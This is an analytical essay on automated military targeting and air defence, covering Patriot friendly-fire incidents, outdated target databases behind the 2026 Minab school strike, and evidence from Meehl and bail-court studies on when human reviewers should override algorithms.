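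The Post also reports that the second battery's detection made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. This would have been reasonable if the two detections had been independent. Under the rule in the earlier table, when one track in 100,000 is hostile, a single alarm has a 1 percent chance of being right. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), which raises the chance to 91 percent. But if whatever causes a false alarm in one battery always causes one in the other, the chance stays at 1 percent. Batteries of the same design, scanning the same patch of sky, are likely to share some causes of error.

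The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units now needed specific permission for every shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get it. The new rule protected friendly aircraft but left the Patriots of little use against the missiles they had been sent to stop. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

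A large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot, so Hawley does not conclude that armies should give up automatic fire. He wants crews who know when to trust the system and when to check it more closely, which takes more training than the Army has provided. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but he says incidents like those of 2003 still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departs from its script.

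Crews on other systems have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, an American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet. The crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Friendly fire also happens without an automated rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down three American jets in March 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, describes the loss of another on 4 December, this time to an American aircraft. Neither report attributes the losses to automation. Pilots face the same base rates as software, and mistakes are likely wherever friendly aircraft greatly outnumber hostile ones.

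### When two fixed rules drive each other

Rules on opposing sides can combine badly, just as two rules within one army did in the F/A-18 case. Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and each has alert levels from 0 (normal) to 4 (ready to fire). Each army raises its level by one if the other's level is above 0 and at least as high as its own.

At first both are at 0 and nothing happens. Then a faulty radar sends the northern army to level 1. The southern army sees this and goes to 1. The northern army now sees an alert as high as its own, so it goes to 2. Writing the northern level first, the sequence is

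1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 2–2, 3–2, 3–3, 4–3, 4–4.

Only the original alarm was false. By the second step the southern army really is on alert, so repairing the radar does not end the crisis. Each side now has accurate intelligence about the other and can truthfully say that it is only responding.

Suppose each army has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, independently of the other. The chance of at least one false alarm between them in a year is 1 − 0.999^730, or about 52 percent. With these rules, if nobody intervenes, that is also the chance that both armies reach the highest level at least once.

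A small change in the rule's wording prevents the spiral. If each army raises its alert level only when the other's is higher than its own, the sequence stops with both at level 1. The alarm has still put both armies on alert, so they also need a rule for lowering their levels.

More generally, what matters is how strongly each side reacts. Let the northern army set its alert at *j* times the southern level, plus 1 for the false alarm, on a scale with no upper limit. The southern army sets its alert at *k* times the northern level. If *jk* is below 1, the northern level settles at

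1 / (1 − *jk*).

With *j* = *k* = 0.5, the level settles at 1.33. With both at 0.9, it settles at about 5.3, so the loop has multiplied a small error fivefold. If *jk* is 1 or more, the levels never settle. One side can therefore prevent a spiral alone. If an opponent responds with 1.25 times the army's level, the army can prevent a spiral by keeping its own multiple below 0.8, but it then responds more weakly to a real threat.

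There is little evidence for such spirals outside models, but the 2003 war provides one real example of a defensive response prompting another. Besides the two shootdowns, the Defense Science Board lists an American aircraft whose pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) identifies the aircraft as an F-16 that the battery's radar had targeted as a possible threat. The incident shows how one side's precaution can trigger the other's, but it was a single exchange between allies, and a person fired the shot.

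False alarms that could start an escalation between two automatic rules are better documented than the escalation itself. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko falsely reported an American missile launch. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction, so the episode can't show how far two automatic rules would have escalated.

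## Old decisions that stay in force

The Patriot's missile criteria were too broad, but the software applied them again to every new track. Nobody rechecks a stored decision like this, so in June the aid agency's list still showed the north road as cleared, even though its bridge was cracked.

### How an entry loses its date and its reasons

Suppose the surveyor wrote in her notebook on 12 March that the river was low, that loaded trucks were crossing without trouble and that she could see only two of the bridge's three piers. In her report to the agency, she shortened this to "passable, look again after the rains". The clerk who entered it in the database could choose only "cleared" or "closed", and picked "cleared". A route program copies that word every night and gives the copy the new date. In June the logistics officer sees the route marked in green, with that morning's date beside it.

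Each person acted sensibly, because convoy planners can't work from a pile of notebooks. But the entry no longer includes the date of the inspection, the state of the river or the advice to look again, and the officer would need those details to doubt it. Copying also makes one observation look like several. If the route program, the drivers' map and the weekly security bulletin all show "cleared", she may count three confirmations, although all of them come from one visit to the bridge.

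Keeping an entry also takes less work than changing it. The clerk needed a report to add the road and would need another to remove it, but the road stays on the list if nobody does anything. The remedy is re-vetting, which means checking whether the grounds for an earlier decision still hold. That is hard when the entry is only the word "cleared", because a reviewer can't tell what the grounds were.

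### How many old entries are wrong

Armies keep lists of sites that they might attack, and each entry depends on somebody's conclusion about what a building is for. Suppose a share *r* of the sites changes use each year, and none changes back. If *S* is the share of entries that are still right, it falls at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = −*rS*,

because only an entry that is still right can become wrong. Starting from a list with no errors, *S* = e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, and the share of wrong entries is

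1 − e^(−*rt*).

At 2 percent a year, about 13 percent of entries are wrong after seven years, or 130 in a list of 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative, as are the others in this table:

| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 3 years | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 6% | 13% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 39% | 63% |

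The right-hand columns are plausible. American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation.

Real sites change at different rates. If half the list changes at 0.5 percent a year and the other half at 3.5 percent, the total after seven years is almost the same, about 126 wrong entries in 1,000. But 109 of them are in the faster half, so analysts who know which kinds of building tend to change hands can find most of the errors by checking half the list. Not every wrong entry endangers civilians, since a former barracks may now be an empty lot rather than a school.

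### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes pictures from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2017 a football pitch was visible from above. Just Security notes that maps clearly labelled the school.

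The Decoder reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the site several times over the years without updating the database entry, which still classified the building as a naval facility.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. Congress's audit office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

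The New York Times found that the imagery planners used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was taken roughly three years after the fence went up and should have shown it. The classification would then be older than the imagery, so the age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to check them to see what the building was now, and then change the entry.

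Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated entries. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. His sources, who are anonymous, say that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

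The attack on Iran began on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a working day there. When staff at the school learned that Tehran was under attack, they decided to close it and started calling parents. Many parents had not yet arrived when missiles began hitting the area at about 11:22. One or more American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed much of the school.

Counts of the dead differ:

- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, including 120 children.
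- A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 dead in this strike and another at Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It put 22 of them at Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.
- Iranian state media reported 168 dead in all, by Gulf News's account, but 168 children and 14 adults by Cohen's.
- The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke in March of "a reported 168" pupils, staff and others, in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026).
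- Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March.
- Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gave at least 175 in April.

Türk's wording suggests that 168 was a total and that the version with 14 more adults is a misreading. The later figure of 156 is probably the best available, because Iranian officials revised their counts as they identified bodies.

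Iranian news outlets were calling the building a girls' school by 1:47 that afternoon, though it also taught boys. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that American forces could have reconsidered their identification of the building after those reports and before later strikes.

### How speed affects checking

O'Connor writes that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target.

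An invented example shows why pace matters. Suppose 50 analysts each spend eight hours a day checking targets, and a proper check, with recent pictures and a search of public sources, takes two hours. Together they can check 200 targets a day. Suppose also that 13 percent of entries are wrong, as in the seven-year example, and that checks catch 90 percent of those.

| Targets struck per day | Targets checked | Wrong entries on the list | Wrong entries struck |
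|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13 | about 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 26 | about 3 |
| 500 | 200 | 65 | about 42 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 130 | about 107 |

Up to 200 targets a day, mistaken strikes increase in proportion to the number of targets. Above that, every extra target goes unchecked, so ten times as many targets lead to about 80 times as many mistaken strikes. A program that compiles targets faster can have this effect without making any errors of its own, if the army does not also hire more people to check them. The analysts could instead spend 24 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, but they will find few mistakes if that is only long enough to reread the entry.

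Armies can do much of this checking before a war. In the example, 50 analysts could check 1,000 fixed sites in five days. Representative Thomas Massie, who cited the strike in an impeachment resolution against Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, told reporters, "There's no fog of war on the first day." His claim is too strong for targets that move, but the school had been in the same place for years. Officials told Bloomberg News that President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which cut the time for compiling targets.

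The military also had too few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Just Security criticises Hegseth for trying to dismantle the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm while pushing for faster targeting with AI.

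Busy people can easily come to ignore warnings about old data. At the illustrative rate of 2 percent a year, a seven-year-old entry is still right 87 percent of the time. An officer who dismisses every such warning will usually be right, and if nobody studies the results of the strikes, she may never learn that the other 13 percent were wrong. Checking all 1,000 entries would take 2,000 hours and catch 117 wrong ones. That is about 17 hours per error, which is little time to spend to avoid firing a missile at the wrong building.

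### What the investigations have found

Within a week, Cohen reports, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment pointed to a US strike. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had reached the same preliminary finding and blamed outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the military could not treat the attack as "a blameless mistake", because it had failed to take all feasible precautions.

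The full findings remain secret. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

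The Pentagon also skipped a step that might have helped it learn from the Minab strike. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always do a third stage of assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered one by early July, according to Cohen. A US official told him the formal investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

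Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse without it.

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, as one would expect if the target list was outdated and the missile accurately hit the listed location. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. In its view, the failure to update the targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. It said the United States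 knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

If CNN's account of the ignored warnings is right, it supports the finding of recklessness. A commander who sees a warning and overrides it has made a different mistake from one who never learns that an entry is old. But until the Pentagon releases its report, the public can't tell who saw which warning, or whether any were about the school in particular.

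### The dispute over AI's part

Critics began to blame AI within days of the strike. American planners had used a lot of it. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and proposed ways to do so. Anthropic's language model Claude, part of the system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

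Other officials blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the Minab compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Human analysts missed the new walls and entrance in satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information, and even an internet search could have turned up the school.

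Later reports blamed automation more. On 18 September, Bloomberg News reported that officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor's summary of the press reports two months later also lists over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

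Many of these claims are compatible. Albergotti's sources and the later reports agree that people had classified the building years earlier, and no public evidence shows that a program examined a picture of the school and labelled it a naval base. Palantir's software could also have worked as designed while officers relied on it too much, for example by treating a site's presence on Maven's screen as a sign that somebody had recently checked it. But none of these reports explains what the officials meant by over-reliance, which could also refer to how planners ranked or reviewed targets.

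The claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike is harder to defend. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before the reports about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings. Even his article raises the worry that human reviewers can't keep up as AI compiles targets faster. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. It argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures and make them part of how an institution works.

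Feldstein told O'Connor that when software does most of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. The analyst's tool and the target database were not linked, whether or not anybody used Maven. If 13 percent of the database's entries are wrong, a planner who prepares ten targets a week from it passes on one or two wrong entries, and might notice something odd about them. A program that draws 1,000 targets from it in a day passes on about 130.

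### Whether slower human targeting would have avoided the strike

The history of the database entry suggests that AI was not the main cause, and that an army working slowly and without AI from the same database would probably also have struck the school. People had at least six years to correct the entry after the analyst's note, but those who reviewed the site in that time left the entry unchanged. More time to reread it would not have helped, because it contained no sign of the school.

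People have made terrible targeting errors without AI. Crootof compares Minab with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and with the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. O'Connor recalls the American warship *Vincennes*, whose overwhelmed crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. But the Kabul strike and the airliner shootdown were decisions made under time pressure about something that had just appeared, so they reveal little about how a patient planner would handle an old list.

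Slower work would have helped in other ways. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings because they were in a hurry, so with more time they might have heeded them. American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

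Iran closed its schools once the attack was under way, so a slower campaign that reached Minab a day later might, by luck, have destroyed an empty building, even though the entry would have been just as wrong.

A check could have saved the school only if an analyst carried it out, looked at something outside the database, and recognised what she saw. Suppose analysts have time to check one target in five, as on the busiest day in the earlier example. Suppose also that analysts look outside the database in 30 percent of checks, and that nine in ten of those checks would reveal the school. The chance of catching the error is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 5 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with more checks, better checks or both. The percentages are again invented.

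| | One target in five checked | Every target checked |
|---|---|---|
| **30% of checks go outside the database** | 5% | 27% |
| **All checks go outside the database** | 18% | 90% |

On these figures, the chance of hitting the school would still be 73 percent if people slowed down enough to check everything, and 82 percent if they insisted on outside sources without slowing down. The mistake becomes unlikely only if they do both. The real percentages are unknown, but slower human targeting from the same database would probably not have been enough unless people also used the extra time to check other sources.

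Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and flag suspicious ones for people to review. The military already had computer vision that could find changes between satellite pictures. But according to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have used it only after noticing an anomaly themselves, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect one.

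## Facts that matter in only one case

The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so the target database could have included it. Other decisive facts, such as the cracked bridge on the north road, are never recorded because they arise only once and the database has no field for them. These are context-specific factors, which are decisive in one situation but are missing from the system's data or appear there too rarely for the system to learn from them.

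### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the formula. In Meehl's 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, the imaginary formula gives a 90 percent chance of a visit and is based on 750 cases, none of which involved a broken leg.

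The researcher could collect more cases until some broken legs turned up, but many other rare events also keep people at home. The aid agency has the same problem. Suppose 500 kinds of rare event could each make the north road the wrong choice, such as a large funeral or an unexploded shell, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. The agency's 730 days of records have only a 7 percent chance of including any particular kind, so they will cover about 35 of the 500. Yet the chance that at least one of these events happens on a given day is

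1 − 0.9999^500 = 4.9%,

or about 18 days a year. Even twenty years of records would include only about half of the 500 kinds, and most of those records would describe a conflict that had since changed.

Recording a rare fact does not ensure that a model gives it much weight. Suppose the agency adds bridge damage to the model's inputs. Its records include two days with a damaged bridge, and the road was closed on both. Two examples could be a coincidence, so developers usually pull such estimates towards the average. One way is to add imaginary average days to the count. If the road is closed on 4 percent of all days and the developers add 50 imaginary ones, the estimated chance of a closure when the bridge is damaged is

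(2 + 50 × 0.04) / (2 + 50) = 7.7%.

That is below the agency's 10 percent threshold, so the trucks would still go north.

The developers have good reason for this caution. If the records include 100 harmless oddities, each seen on a single day, about four will fall on days when the road was closed. A model that relied on single examples would treat all four as decisive. Making an exception for the bridge would also barely improve results in tests on past cases, because getting one more day in 10,000 right raises accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

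The logistics officer does not need any examples, because she knows that loaded trucks can't cross a broken bridge. Meehl explained the broken leg in a similar way. It belongs to a wider class of injuries that stop people moving about, and going to the cinema requires moving about. Her knowledge comes from how bridges and trucks work, which a model trained only on road records has no way to learn. (Language models learn from much broader material, so they can sometimes make the connection.)

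### Broken legs that are not there

Meehl thought people would overrule formulas far too often if they were free to do so whenever a case looked special. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the count in Meehl's 1954 book of 16 to 20 studies that compared experts with formulas. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one.

In one of these studies, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 university students. A formula predicted the same grades from only two numbers, a test score and the student's rank at school. The counsellors had both numbers, plus other test results and an interview of up to an hour. Eleven of them did worse than the formula, and the other three beat it by no more than chance could explain. Counsellors who could adjust the formula's prediction also tended to do worse than the formula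 alone, although that result was only borderline significant. The interviews had given the counsellors many apparent reasons to treat a student as an exception, and on balance those reasons were misleading.

Grove and Meehl (1996) later found much the same in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, which covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as 60 percent correct against 50 percent. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common, so they do not point to a kind of problem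 that should be left to people.

The fuller analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and experts in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the method of analysis. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person concerned.

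Grove and Meehl argue that the odds matter even in a single decision. They are answering the common objection that statistics describe groups, whereas a doctor or an officer has to deal with one particular case. In their example, a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five, and he would be foolish to ignore the odds. They also reject the suggestion that professionals can simply use both a formula and expert judgment, because when the two disagree about a college applicant, the college still has to admit or reject him.

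People can supply information for a decision without making the decision themselves. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, psychiatrists rated patients on matters such as personality, and a formula combined those ratings with other facts. The formula correctly predicted the outcome for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatric staff's own predictions. The aid agency could divide the work in the same way. The officer would report that the bridge had cracked, and a rule written by the planners would close the road.

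The evidence in these studies applies less to war than to clinics and colleges. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula from one clinic will usually still beat the experts in another, because a formula with a 20 percent advantage would stay ahead even if it lost half of it. But they make an exception when there is a positive reason to think the new cases are extremely unlike the old ones. An army that changes its sensors or faces an opponent with new tactics has such a reason. Its officers may not do better than the formula, though, because their habits also come from the old conditions.

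### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose an unrecorded fact makes a program's answer wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the program is right in 90 percent of the others. Used alone, it is right 85.5 percent of the time. A reviewer who notices four in five of these facts corrects 4 percent of all cases. But she may also mistake some ordinary cases, at random, for special ones and override the program there. If there are only two possible answers, nine in ten of those overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the rest correct a wrong one.

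| Ordinary cases that she overrides | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| 2% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 81.9% |
| 20% | 74.3% |

Reviewers need more restraint in overriding a program when decisive facts are rarer. If such facts occur in 5 percent of cases, a reviewer improves on the program only if she accepts its predictions in about 95 percent of ordinary cases. If they occur in 1 percent, she has to accept its predictions in 99 percent of ordinary cases.

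### What happened when judges overruled an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the effect of judges overriding an algorithm's recommendations in the bail courts of a large American city. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial, and a judge made the decision. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

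A strict judge can reduce misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, just by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate how the people in jail would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For each level of risk, the researchers measured how misconduct changed as judges released a larger share, and extended that trend to a judge who released everyone.

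On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The successful judges seem to have done better by using facts that the algorithm lacked. They had about as many years of experience as the other judges and used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they detained more of the low-risk people who came before them next.

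Some people can recognise the facts that really matter in a single case, but it is hard to know who they are. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overruled a test made worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit. Algorithmic predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also received information about the patient's context.

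The 90 percent figure should not be applied to war. Bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court learns what happened to everyone they release. The city had also fitted its algorithm to local defendants and updated it several times. An officer reviewing a strike has to weigh several aims, often never learns who died, and may be using software built for another place. Two of the problems probably do apply in war. Officers are likely to overreact, since an ambush is at least as vivid as a court case, and good reviewers are likely to be hard to find, because few armies will ever have 610 comparable decisions with known outcomes for one officer.

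The two kinds of error also differ more in the harm they do in war. If killing a family is 20 times as bad as letting a real target escape, an officer should hold fire whenever the chance that the target is a family is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. She would be right to do so even if most of her vetoes turned out to be unnecessary. This is a good argument for letting reviewers cancel strikes on slight evidence but requiring much stronger evidence to add a target. It applies less well to air defence, where the Patriot crews could also have got people killed by holding fire.

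### The van at Barisha

The vehicle that Maven spotted at Barisha, in Syria, on the night of 26 October 2019 was a van carrying three men. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi reports that human observers had missed the van, and that the ground commander called in the attack after Maven detected it.

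According to Michigan Public (2020), the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, were driving their friend Barakat Barakat home. Both cousins died, and Barakat lost his right arm. He said they had been working at an olive press.

Correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it or why it is there, and the decision to fire depended on those facts. Grove and Meehl concede that statistics alone don't settle which group a case belongs to. The choice of group matters a great deal here, because a fair number of vans approaching a commando raid at night might carry fighters, while hardly any vans taking labourers home from an olive press would.

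Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* describes the 14-page review in which the US military rejected Barakat's account and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. WFDD reports that the Pentagon considered the men enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots as their van approached American troops. According to Michigan Public (2023), however, the troops fired the warning shots only seconds before the airstrikes, and the Pentagon offered no evidence that the men were combatants beyond the troops' split-second assessment. It also did not contact the survivor. The Pentagon later opened a second review, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

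The van's failure to stop is stronger evidence of an attack if the driver had time to react to the warning shots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the troops think there is a 10 percent chance that the van carries attackers, and that 95 percent of attackers would keep driving. If ordinary drivers have a minute to react and only 10 percent of them keep driving, a van that does so is about 51 percent likely to be hostile. If they have only a few seconds and 80 percent are still moving, the chance is about 12 percent. A report that the van "ignored warning shots" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the time the driver had to react.

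Without Maven, the troops might have noticed the van later and fired anyway, or it might have gone past. The software's ability to spot things can also protect soldiers. Lawfare describes another American raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. In both raids, the software gave people one more thing to decide about, with very little time to identify it.

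### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike can't show whether such software makes mistakes more common. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has figures for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises them as published by The Intercept:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
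|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the 54 additional deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, that change could easily be chance.

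Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes had changed too. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired American general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically", though the White House would not explicitly confirm or deny the change (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

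Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without any software. Nine months of the "before" period also fell under the looser rules, so comparing the two periods does not cleanly separate Maven's effect from the policy's. Monthly figures would help a little, because a jump in the spring of 2017 would point to the rules, while a jump early in 2018 would fit Maven better. A more convincing test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it.

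Maven's managers may have treated Somalia as a place where mistakes mattered less. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. If commanders there generally accepted more risk, that would be another reason for high casualties, with or without Maven.

The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the deaths in Somalia rose. The available data can't rule out that they would have risen further without Maven.

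### Whether human reviewers supply the missing fact

Armies often answer worries about automated targeting by saying a person reviews the output. In the best-known success of such a reviewer, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet false alarm in 1983. In Scharre's account, the satellite system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had so many. He also knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

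Suppose Petrov had initially thought a real attack and a false alarm equally likely. If one real first strike in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, the odds against a real attack become 500 to 1. The system already had the number of missiles and showed it on his screen. Petrov added an idea of how a nuclear war would start.

Petrov may not have been typical. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. His decision is also famous because it was right. An officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a real, limited attack would have deprived his country of its few minutes of warning.

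Experiments show more clearly how ordinary people respond to a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

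The participants were members of the public whose mistakes couldn't kill anyone, so the experiment can't show how often a trained officer would defer. It also compared different people instead of training the same ones. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course will make reviewers more critical, since the course might only take them from distrust to too much trust.

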